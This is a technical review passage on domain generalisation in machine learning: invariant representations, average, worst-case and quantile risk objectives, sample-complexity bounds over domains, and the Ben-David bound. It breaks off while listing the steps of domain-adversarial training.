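# Domain generalisation through invariant representations: worst-case risk on unseen domains and the need for target-domain information

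## Learning from some domains to predict in others

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictor on data from some settings so that it also works in settings absent from the training data. The settings may be hospitals, cameras, countries or drawing styles. Machine learning usually assumes that training examples and future cases come from the same distribution. Domain generalisation concerns what a learner can still achieve when they do not.

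Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), for example, trained a neural network to tell whether small patches cut from slides of lymph-node tissue contain tumour, as part of *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications. They trained it on 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and it correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from the same slides. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% at another hospital, which the researchers chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half of the patches contained tumour, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

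Difficulty alone cannot account for the low accuracy on the new hospital's patches. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine, accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although results varied a good deal between runs (standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.8 points over ten random seeds). Earlier work on similar slides had traced most of the variation between hospitals to staining, the dyeing of tissue that makes cells visible under a microscope.

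Larger models have not solved the problem. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports shortfalls in robustness in all 20 of the pathology foundation models it tested, which are large networks pre-trained on tissue images for reuse. A simple classifier can identify the hospital of origin from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, one of the Berlin institutes behind the work. In one case, a model that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal.

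### Domains, risk and ordinary training

A domain is a probability distribution over inputs and labels. The literature on invariant predictors calls it an environment. In the tumour case, the input $x$ is a patch and the label $y$ is "tumour" or "normal". Each hospital $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, which determines what patches look like there and how often they contain tumour. The three training hospitals are the source domains, and the hospital where the researchers test the network is the target domain.

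A loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x)$ when the label is $y$. The 0-1 loss, for example, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor $f$ on domain $d$ is its expected loss under that domain:

$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_d}\left[\ell(Y, f(X))\right].$$

With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The tumour network had an estimated risk of 0.068 on its source hospitals and 0.297 on the target.

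We cannot compute a risk exactly because we have only examples from $P_d$, not the distribution itself. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) therefore picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(y_i, f(x_i))$. A predictor that gets one patch in four wrong has an empirical risk of 0.25. With several source domains, ERM pools their data and ignores which domain each example came from. This simple method has proved hard to beat.

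The Bayes predictor has the lowest possible expected loss at every input. If seven in ten patches of a certain appearance contain tumour, the Bayes predictor under the 0-1 loss predicts "tumour" for all of them and is still wrong three times in ten.

We can split a predictor $f$ into an encoder $e$, which computes a representation $Z = e(X)$, and a second, usually simpler, predictor $h$, which maps the representation to a label, so that $f(x) = h(e(x))$. For example, an encoder might reduce a patch to two numbers, the average size of the cell nuclei and the average colour, and $h$ then applies a threshold. In a neural network, the encoder is nearly everything except the last layer. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) describes the common strategy as first learning an encoder, then training $h$ on the source by ordinary risk minimisation in the hope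 that it also has low risk on the target.

The support of a distribution is the set of values that have positive probability. Suppose one laboratory's slides have a colour between 2 and 5 on some scale and another's lie between 4 and 7. The supports overlap only from 4 to 5. The first laboratory's data contain no slide at 6, however many slides it contributes, so how a predictor trained on them behaves at 6 depends on how it extrapolates.

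### Generalisation and adaptation

In domain generalisation the learner gets no data from the target domain, while in domain adaptation it gets some, usually inputs without labels, such as slides from the new hospital that no pathologist has annotated. When Koh and colleagues added an annotated slide from the target hospital, they were no longer doing domain generalisation, and their gain of twelve points suggests how much a little target data can help. They also treat subpopulation shift as a separate problem, in which every test domain already appears in training and only the proportions change.

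Blanchard and colleagues (2011) gave an early formulation of the problem, using blood samples. An expert sorts some patients' cells into types by hand, and a classifier must then sort later patients' cells. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) used the same example in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* and proposed to learn features that transfer to new patients without retraining. They objected that adaptation has to start again for every patient, and time matters in diagnosis.

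The two problems are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method by Blanchard and colleagues in which the classifier takes the distribution of a domain's inputs as an extra input. Using it on a new patient requires a batch of that patient's unlabelled cells, but no new training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write that predicting without target data requires assuming that some statistical regularity holds across the training domains and the target, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it. A predictor has a separate risk on every possible target, so the goal can be a low average risk or a low maximum risk.

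### What can change between domains

Any domain's distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of each kind of shift.

- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
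- Label shift: the labels become more or less frequent, but each label looks the same as before. A disease is more common at one hospital than at another, with identical symptoms.
- Concept shift: the relation between input and label itself changes. A revised treatment protocol gives patients with the same features a different outcome.

Butler and colleagues add the case of new imaging equipment, which changes how a disease looks in the data but not how common it is.

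Label shift can change the right answer for an individual input. Suppose a finding is four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. If half of all patients are ill, 80% of those with the finding are ill. If one patient in ten is ill, only 31% of those with the finding are ill. The best guess for the same patient changes from "ill" to "healthy", even though the disease presents in the same way in both populations.

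Most theory about invariant representations assumes covariate shift or something close to it. Muandet and colleagues defended the assumption for blood cells by arguing that a cell's type is a stable function of its chemical attributes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think the assumption is likely to hold for most of the image benchmarks, since a dog is still a dog whether it is drawn or photographed. It is at least plausible for tumour patches, since whether an image contains tumour should not depend on which hospital sent it.

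Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the source and target have different supports, because the probability of a label given an input is undefined in a domain where that input never occurs. If one laboratory stains every slide dark and another stains every slide pale, no image occurs at both, so no amount of data could show whether the relation between image and label has changed.

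Real shifts usually combine several kinds. Butler and colleagues consider joint shifts, in which several factors change at once, more common than not in healthcare. Even a benchmark designed to isolate one kind of shift can contain another. *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person videos, was designed to vary the inputs and limit concept shift, but the mix of labels still changes when one filming location serves as the target.

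Classifying a shift by its statistical type does not identify its cause. In a fictional case that Butler and colleagues describe, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently there. They reweight the data, the standard correction for covariate shift, but this helps little. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be calibrated.

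### Why invariance was expected to help

Suppose hospital A stains its slides dark and contributes 90 tumour patches and 10 normal ones, while hospital B stains pale and contributes 10 tumour patches and 90 normal ones. A predictor that uses only colour gets 180 of the 200 training patches right. At a third hospital that also stains dark, it labels every patch as tumour, so it is wrong on half of them if half are normal.

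If the encoder discards colour, two patches $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in their stain have the same representation, $e(x) = e(x')$, so $h(e(x)) = h(e(x'))$ for every $h$. The predictor therefore cannot use any correlation between colour and tumour in the training data. This basic argument for invariant representations is correct but limited.

The engineer doesn't need to know that colour is the problem. Colour differs between hospitals, so an encoder whose output has the same distribution at every source hospital has to drop it, along with any scanner artefacts that nobody thought of. Muandet and colleagues based their method on this idea. It searches for a transformation of the inputs that makes the training domains as similar as possible while preserving the relation between input and label.

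*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the danger this argument addresses is real. The study built training sets of equal size from two hospitals' tissue slides, varying the association between hospital and diagnosis from none to as strong as possible. In the test set, the two were always unrelated. Across six pathology models and four datasets, accuracy fell as the association in training grew, and it fell substantially for most combinations of model and dataset.

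Discarding domain information can also discard information needed for prediction. An encoder that maps every patch to zero is perfectly invariant but useless. Hospitals A and B have different tumour rates, so a feature that tracks tumour faithfully is distributed differently in each, and strictly requiring the same distribution would penalise it. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a standard correction that estimates and removes each hospital's effect on the average and spread of the features. ComBat lowered their summary score, which combines accuracy with its stability as the association grows, in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14.

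Learned removal has done better in at least one study. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) attaches a small trainable adapter to a frozen pathology model. It trains a classifier to predict the hospital from the adapter's output, while training the adapter to make the classifier fail. The hospital became much harder to predict, and accuracy on the disease held steady or improved. Invariance therefore need not reduce accuracy, but the argument above does not guarantee that accuracy will be preserved.

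### The recurring image datasets, and CLIP

Five collections of images recur in experiments on domain generalisation, and DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released, includes them all.

| Dataset | Images | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Animals, people and objects | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 |
| VLCS | Photographs of common objects | Four older photo collections (VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09) | 5 |
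| OfficeHome | Things found in offices and homes | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals, from automatic cameras | Four camera locations | 10 |
| DomainNet | A wide range of objects | Clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photograph, sketch | 345 |

Researchers usually train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. Accuracy can differ widely between the domains of a dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ordinary training on three of the four PACS domains and reached 97.8% when the fourth was photographs and 78.0% when it was cartoons.

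Many newer experiments start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it learns by contrastive training. For each image, the text that came with it is the positive, and the texts of other images are the negatives. Training pushes the representation of the image towards its positive and away from the negatives. In the form that Ruan and colleagues use, the loss for an image with representation $Z$ and positive text $A$ is

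$$-\log\frac{\exp s(A,Z)}{\sum_{A'}\exp s(A',Z)},$$

where $s$ scores how well a text and an image fit and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. With three negatives and equal scores everywhere, the model is guessing among four texts and the loss is $\log 4$, about 1.39. If the positive scores 3 points above each negative, the loss drops to about 0.14.

Contrastive training can also use images alone, commonly with an altered copy of the same picture, such as a cropped or recoloured one, as the positive. An altered sketch is still a sketch, but a photograph and a sketch of a dog may well have similar captions, so CLIP's training favours placing them close together. Ruan and colleagues offer this as an explanation of CLIP's robustness, though they concede that some captions mention the style ("a sketch of a dog").

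Similarly, in pathology, the two models that Carretero and colleagues tested that were trained on both images and text encoded the hospital less strongly than the four trained on images alone. The use of text may not explain this, since there were only two such models and they also differed from the others in other ways. Contrastive training can also target stain and scanner bias directly. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training of this kind raised a robustness score for every pathology model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366, with comparatively small changes in how well the features separated the tissue classes.

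## Average, worst-case and quantile risk across domains

Anyone comparing two predictors across many domains has to decide how to combine many risks into one number. Suppose that domains come from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, under which some kinds of hospital are common and others rare. The average-case objective is the mean risk over that distribution:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{Q}}\left[R_d(f)\right].$$

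The worst-case objective needs a family $\mathcal{D}$ of possible domains but no probabilities. Only the highest risk in the family counts:

$$\min_f\; \max_{d\in\mathcal{D}} R_d(f).$$

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, proposed an objective between these two. It minimises the $q$-quantile of the risk, which is the smallest number $t$ such that the risk is at most $t$ on at least a fraction $q$ of domains:

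$$\min_f\; \inf\left\{t : \Pr_{d\sim\mathcal{Q}}\left(R_d(f)\le t\right)\ge q\right\}.$$

At $q=0.5$ this is the median risk. At $q=1$ it is the worst-case risk, except that domains with probability zero no longer count.

The three objectives can rank the same predictors differently. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a predictor with an average error of 0.25 may make no errors on three quarters of domains and be wrong on every case in the rest. A predictor that gets a quarter of cases wrong in every domain has the same average error, but its worst-case error is 0.25 rather than 1. The first predictor has the lower quantile error at $q=0.7$ (0 against 0.25), and the second has the lower one at $q=0.9$ (0.25 against 1).

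Eastwood and colleagues argue that a good average can hide failure on many domains, while training for the worst case makes a predictor too cautious, because the worst case rarely happens. Their alternative has a cost too. A quantile takes no account of how bad things are beyond it, so at $q=0.7$ the remaining 30% of domains could have an error of 0.3 or of 1 without changing the score. The superquantile, which averages the risks beyond the quantile, does count them. The right level depends on the application, and in medicine they suggest that people should set it. (The IDG risk of Ruan and colleagues also contains a worst case, but over predictors that are optimal on the source, not over domains.)

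### What a few domains reveal about the worst one

Suppose 5% of hospitals use a scanner on which a predictor fails. If four training hospitals are picked at random, the probability that none of them uses the scanner is $0.95^4$, about 0.81, so the training data will probably include no examples of the failure. Bringing this probability under 0.05 takes 59 hospitals, or 299 if only 1% of hospitals use the scanner.

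More data from the same hospitals does not help, because the training patches in the tumour example, however numerous, amount to only three draws for this purpose, one for each hospital. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, counted the domains in the standard benchmarks. The datasets in DomainBed have between three and six. In WILDS, the tumour dataset has five, and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 323, one for each automatic camera.

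The calculation also assumes that the training domains are a random sample. Hospitals that share slides with researchers may well be larger and better equipped than those that do not. If the harmful scanner is found only in small hospitals that never share data, adding more participating hospitals will not reveal it.

Without some restriction on how domains may differ, no learner can control the worst-case risk. Suppose the family of possible domains contains a domain and a copy of it with every label reversed. A predictor is wrong on the copy wherever it is right on the original, and vice versa, so its two error rates add up to 1 and the larger is at least 0.5. Even with a restricted family, unlimited data from the training domains may not determine the worst-case risk, which is a separate problem from having seen too few domains.

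### Min-max training over observed domains

Ordinary training on pooled data aims at the average over the training domains. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two candidate predictors. One has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while the other has none on half of the domains and 0.5 on the other half. ERM picks the uneven predictor, whose average is 0.25. Min-max training picks the even one, because it minimises the highest training risk:

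$$\min_f\; \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}} \hat{R}_g(f),$$

where $\hat{R}_g$ is the average loss on the training examples from group or domain $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version for neural networks, usually called GroupDRO (for "distributionally robust optimisation").

GroupDRO protects against every mixture of the observed groups. If a predictor has errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 at three hospitals, its error on any mixture of their patients is a weighted average of those numbers and cannot exceed 0.20. A fourth hospital with a new scanner is not a mixture of the first three, so the predictor's error there can exceed 0.20.

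Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on groups that all appeared in training. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Both networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so even the highest group training loss was close to zero and GroupDRO could hardly reduce it further. With early stopping, GroupDRO reached 88.3% on the worst group and ERM 25.0%, though GroupDRO's average accuracy was about three points lower (91.8% against 94.6%). GroupDRO with early stopping also did much better than ERM on the worst group in two other tasks.

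The results are very different when the target is not a mixture of the training domains. In ColoredMNIST, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. The shape of a digit indicates the right class 75% of the time. In the two training domains, red digits belong to the first class with probability 80% and 90%, so colour predicts the class better than shape does. In the target domain this probability is 10%, whereas any mixture of the training domains would give a value between 80% and 90%. In experiments by Eastwood and colleagues, GroupDRO reached 29.0% accuracy on the target and ERM 27.9%, both far worse than guessing.

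*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) goes beyond mixtures of the training domains by allowing negative weights, provided the weights still add up to 1. On ColoredMNIST, eight times the first domain minus seven times the second gives exactly the target, since $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$. In general, such a combination may assign negative probabilities to some examples, in which case it corresponds to no possible domain.

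V-REx, a variant that penalises differences in risk between the training domains, reached 71.6% in the same comparison. A network trained on grey digits, and so unable to use colour, reached 72.1%. V-REx needed a first phase of ordinary training, and reached only 55.2% from a random start. Extrapolation can succeed here because the target differs from the training domains in the same way that they differ from each other, but by much more. An engineer cannot tell from the training data alone whether this will be true of the next hospital.

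### Estimating a quantile from training domains

Eastwood and colleagues turned their objective into a training method called EQRM. It computes the predictor's average loss on each training domain and smooths these averages into a continuous distribution by placing a small bell curve on each one. It then adjusts the predictor to lower the $q$-quantile of that distribution. The smoothed distribution extends beyond the highest of these averages, so the method allows for new domains that are worse than any observed one.

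As $q$ approaches 1, the quantile depends more on the spread of the losses, and training pushes the predictor towards equal risk in every domain. In a small regression example, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance 2, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise whose variance changes between domains. $X_2$ usually predicts $Y$ better than $X_1$ does, but the changing noise makes it unreliable. A predictor that uses only $X_1$ has a mean squared error of 2 in every domain. As $q$ rose, EQRM shifted weight from $X_2$ to $X_1$, which reduced accuracy somewhat in typical domains but made risk more stable across domains.

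A convergence theorem shows that, with enough domains and enough examples in each, the estimated quantile is close to the true one for all predictors in the class at once. More examples per domain reduce the error in the estimated risk, but only more domains reduce the error in the level $q$. With few domains, $q$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, but it can no longer be interpreted as a precise probability.

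iWildCam has enough cameras for a real comparison. The researchers trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others, with 182 species to tell apart. The table gives the loss across the 48 test cameras. CORAL, one of the methods for invariant representations, makes the features of different domains vary in the same way.

| Training method | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
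| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $q=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $q=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $q=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

GroupDRO had a higher maximum than ERM on the test cameras, although it was trained to minimise the maximum over the 243 training cameras. EQRM did better than ERM in every column shown. Its lower mean is surprising because ERM is the method trained to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be too few to be representative, or may be harder than the training cameras. Each value in the last column comes from a single camera, and EQRM with $q=0.75$ had a higher maximum (5.45) than ERM.

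Another experiment used a dataset of molecules with 43,793 test domains. EQRM at $q=0.99$ had about the same mean loss as ERM (0.053 against 0.051) and less than half the maximum loss (7.16 against 16.04). But these domains contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so a very high loss may come from one or two molecules.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork and colleagues ask how many domains a learner must sample before it can expect to do well on new ones. The labels are binary, and the learner chooses a predictor from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers on some set of features. It gets labelled examples from $n$ domains, drawn independently from $\mathcal{Q}$. For an error threshold $\tau$, the failure rate of a predictor $h$ is the share of domains on which its error exceeds the threshold:

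$$F_\tau(h)=\Pr_{d\sim\mathcal{Q}}\left(R_d(h)>\tau\right).$$

The learner succeeds if its predictor has a failure rate of at most $\gamma$, which means that the $(1-\gamma)$-quantile of the error is at most $\tau$. It must succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data. The only assumption about the domains is that a single predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ on all of them, apart from a set of probability zero. The margin $\alpha$ is the gap between the error assumed to be achievable and the error the learner must achieve.

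The number of domains needed for this depends on how freely performance can vary between them. The class $\mathcal{H}$ shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on all domains in one part and above $\tau$ on all domains in the other. The domain shattering dimension $k$ is the size of the largest set that $\mathcal{H}$ shatters.

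Take $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$. To shatter two hospitals, the class must contain a predictor with an error below 0.2 at both, one with an error above 0.3 at both, and, for each hospital, one with an error below 0.2 there and above 0.3 at the other. We then cannot infer anything about a predictor's error at one hospital from good results at the other. If every predictor with an error below 0.2 at the first hospital has an error of at most 0.3 at the second, the class cannot shatter the pair.

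The learner in the upper bound uses min-max training. Suppose it can estimate every error to within $\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $(V+\log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples per domain, where $V$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ (defined below). Suppose also that the best predictor has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha-2\varepsilon$ on every domain. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the min-max predictor $\hat{h}$ satisfies

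$$F_\tau(\hat{h})\le O\!\left(\frac{k\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The proof first shows that the min-max predictor must have an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every training domain, because the best predictor does well there and estimation errors add at most $2\varepsilon$. It then shows that a predictor with a high failure rate is unlikely to meet this bound on all $n$ training domains.

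The second step extends the scanner calculation. For one fixed predictor that fails on 5% of domains, 59 domains were enough to expose the failure with 95% probability. A learner that chooses among a thousand predictors needs more domains, because any of the thousand could pass by luck. The probability that at least one predictor with a failure rate above 5% succeeds on all $n$ sampled domains is at most $1000\times0.95^n$, which falls below 0.05 at 194 domains. For an infinite class, the dimension $k$ limits how many different patterns of success and failure the predictors can produce on the sampled domains. The logarithm of that number grows like $k\log^2 n$, which gives the term in the bound.

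Dwork and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a failure rate below a constant times $(k+\log(1/\delta))/n$, or below a fixed constant when $n$ is small. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a factor of $\log^2 n$, but it applies to a slightly enlarged family of domains and a stricter error threshold (just under 0.222 in the example above, where the upper bound has 0.3).

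The enlargement is necessary because a family can have a high dimension and still be easy to learn. If no input occurs in more than one domain, for example, a learner that knows the family can choose the best answer for each domain without any data. For each shattered domain, the proof therefore adds a counterpart that mixes easy cases with label-reversed cases from that domain. No predictor can meet the stricter threshold on both a domain and its counterpart, so a learner that has seen neither can only guess which it will face.

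The VC dimension $V$ is the standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Dwork and colleagues prove that the domain shattering dimension is at most $O(V\log(1/\alpha))$ for any family of domains, and that some classes and families reach this limit. Any class with a finite VC dimension can therefore learn across domains in this sense from a finite number of them. The limit is too high to be useful in practice for a large neural network. Dwork and colleagues also note that the domain shattering dimension is generally hard to compute.

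The dimension can also be very small. It is at most 1 if no predictor's error differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two domains. No predictor can then have error below $\tau-\alpha$ on one domain and above $\tau$ on another, so the class cannot shatter any pair of domains. A single training domain is then enough. If the domains instead fall into several groups, and those in each group are close enough in this sense to a central domain, the dimension is at most the number of groups.

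One case with dimension 1 is a mild covariate shift, in which each input's density in any domain is between 0.9 and 1.11 times its density in some reference domain. A predictor with an error of 0.3 on one domain then has an error of at most 0.37 on any other. This condition excludes the harder cases in which a target domain contains inputs that never occur in the source.

Outside such cases, the theorem covers all but a fraction $\gamma$ of the domains that $\mathcal{Q}$ produces. With $\gamma=0.01$, a predictor may be wrong about every patient at one hospital in a hundred, and those hospitals may all be of the same kind. Sampling more domains lowers $\gamma$ but never brings it to zero. If the target comes from a different distribution than the training domains, the theorem does not apply. The researchers leave open whether unlabelled data from the target would reduce the number of training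 domains a learner needs.

### How average risk depends on the number of domains

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for average risk. In their construction, all domains share the same $m$ inputs, but random bits in each domain determine the labels. The learner knows each of its $E$ training domains completely and has to work out which labels are more common across domains. This resembles estimating the bias of a coin from $E$ tosses, and more data from one domain is like looking at the same toss again. If each bit has a bias of at least $b$ (0 for a fair coin, 1 for a certain outcome), then for some distribution of domains the expected error exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

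$$c\,\min\!\left(\frac{m-1}{Eb},\;\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{E}}\right),$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant. When the bits are close to fair coins, halving this excess error takes four times as many domains.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a lack of training domains explains the poor results on the usual benchmarks, and that future algorithms will fail on ColoredMNIST because it has only two. These conclusions go beyond the theorem, which covers only cases where the number of domains is at least the VC dimension of the class. The theorem also concerns the least favourable distribution of domains, so it does not rule out that an algorithm with the right assumption could succeed on a particular dataset. EQRM and V-REx both reached more than 71% on ColoredMNIST with two training domains.

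Their experiments still show a clear effect. They generated versions of ColoredMNIST with up to 192 training domains, in which the strength of the link between colour and label varied randomly over the whole range. In the target domain, colour carried no information about the label. They chose settings using validation data from the source domains.

| Training domains | ERM | GroupDRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
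| 4 | 67.0% | 67.1% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Most of the gain came from the first ten domains, and by then the three methods performed almost equally well. The best possible accuracy is about 75%, since shape predicts the label that often. The target lies in the middle of the training range, so this is an easy test. With many domains, the links between colour and label cancel out in the pooled data, so ERM learns to ignore colour. The total amount of data also grew with the number of domains. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) found a similar pattern on the synthetic 2-Moons problem, where its method's test error was below 10% with 20 training domains and below 5% with more than 50.

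### How many examples each domain needs

Most of these results assume plenty of data in each domain. Two theoretical papers from September 2026 try to remove that assumption. Neither reports experiments, and both contain errors in their central proofs.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers ERM on $E$ domains with $N$ examples each. The paper assumes binary labels, a bounded loss, a class with finite VC dimension and a condition that limits how ambiguous the labels can be. Each domain may have its own Bayes predictor. The main theorem bounds how far the training loss of the pooled predictor can exceed that of the separate Bayes predictors. From this Zheng derives a requirement of the form

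$$N\ge\frac{a}{E}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the desired accuracy. With the paper's illustrative constants and a tolerance of 0.1, $a$ is about 921 and $b$ is 50, so four domains would need about 280 examples each and a hundred domains about 59.

The theorem is false as stated. Its proof assumes that one predictor fitted to the pooled data has a training loss no higher than the average for predictors fitted to each domain separately, but the reverse holds, because a separate predictor can always fit its own domain at least as well. Take two domains with the same inputs and opposite labels. Any single predictor is wrong half of the time, averaged over the two domains, while the separate Bayes predictors make no mistakes. The gap stays at 0.5 as $N$ grows, but under the theorem it would shrink to zero. It is still plausible that each domain needs some minimum number of examples, but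 this proof does not establish the formula.

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies training with a penalty on complex predictors, for a bounded, convex loss and predictors from a kernel class (a well-behaved space of functions). The analysis rests on stability: a predictor is $\beta$-stable if replacing one training domain with another changes its average loss by at most $\beta$. The main theorem bounds the gap between target risk and training loss by

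$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+2\sqrt{2}\,M\,\bar{d},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between source and target distributions (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence). A stronger penalty makes $\beta$ smaller, and Zheng concludes that learning from small samples can come with a guarantee.

The first term comes from a misapplied concentration inequality. Consider 100 domains with one example each, where the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing one domain changes the average by at most 0.01, so $\beta=0.01$. According to the paper's inequality, the average loss exceeds its expected value by at least 0.05 with probability at most $e^{-5000}$. But this is the same as getting at least 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has probability about 0.18.

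Even with the first term corrected, the bound would still depend on the distance $\bar{d}$, which, as Zheng acknowledges, a learner cannot estimate without data from the target. If source and target have no inputs in common, the second term is about $2.35M$, which makes the bound vacuous because no loss can exceed $M$.

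## Why matching distributions does not bound target error

Bounds that include a distance between source and target have a longer history in domain adaptation, where the learner also has unlabelled target inputs. The best-known bound motivated researchers to train encoders that make the two domains look alike. But it also contains a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, and an encoder that aligns the domains perfectly can increase that term.

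### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider binary labels, the 0-1 loss and a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors. Writing $S$ for the source and $T$ for the target, they prove that every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$R_T(h)\;\le\; R_S(h)+\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The middle term depends on how often pairs of predictors disagree in each domain:

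$$\tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_S(h\neq h')-\Pr_T(h\neq h')\right|.$$

Suppose two tumour classifiers disagree on 2% of source patches and 30% of target patches. Half the divergence is then at least 0.28, the difference between those rates. Source data provide little basis for choosing between the classifiers, but the choice matters a great deal at the target hospital.

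The last term is the joint error, the lowest total error that any single predictor in the class achieves on the two domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\right].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the predictor that attains this minimum. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $R_T(h)\le R_T(h^*)+\Pr_T(h\neq h^*)$. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If the source error is 0.07, half the divergence is 0.10 and the joint error is 0.05, the target error is at most 0.22.

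Labelled source data are enough to estimate the first term, and unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate the second if the class has a finite VC dimension. The second estimate comes from training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier is wrong on a fraction $q$ of a balanced sample, half the divergence is $1-2q$, so it is 0.9 if the classifier is wrong 5% of the time and 0.1 if it is wrong 45% of the time. To estimate the divergence in the bound, this classifier has to come from the set of functions that mark where two predictors in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. Finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable, and using a worse one underestimates the divergence.

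Estimating the joint error $\lambda$ requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small, and write that if it is large, we cannot hope to find a good target predictor by training only on the source. In domain generalisation, the divergence is also unknown.

### Domain-adversarial training

Predictors can also act on a representation instead of the raw input, and the divergence then depends on the encoder. This suggests training an encoder to keep the source error low and make the domains hard to tell apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2016) describes DANN, a widely used method of this kind. The network has an encoder, a label predictor and a domain classifier, and each round of training goes as follows.

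1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of labelled source examples and a batch of unlabelled target examples.
2. The label predictor classifies the source examples, which gives a label loss $L_y$.
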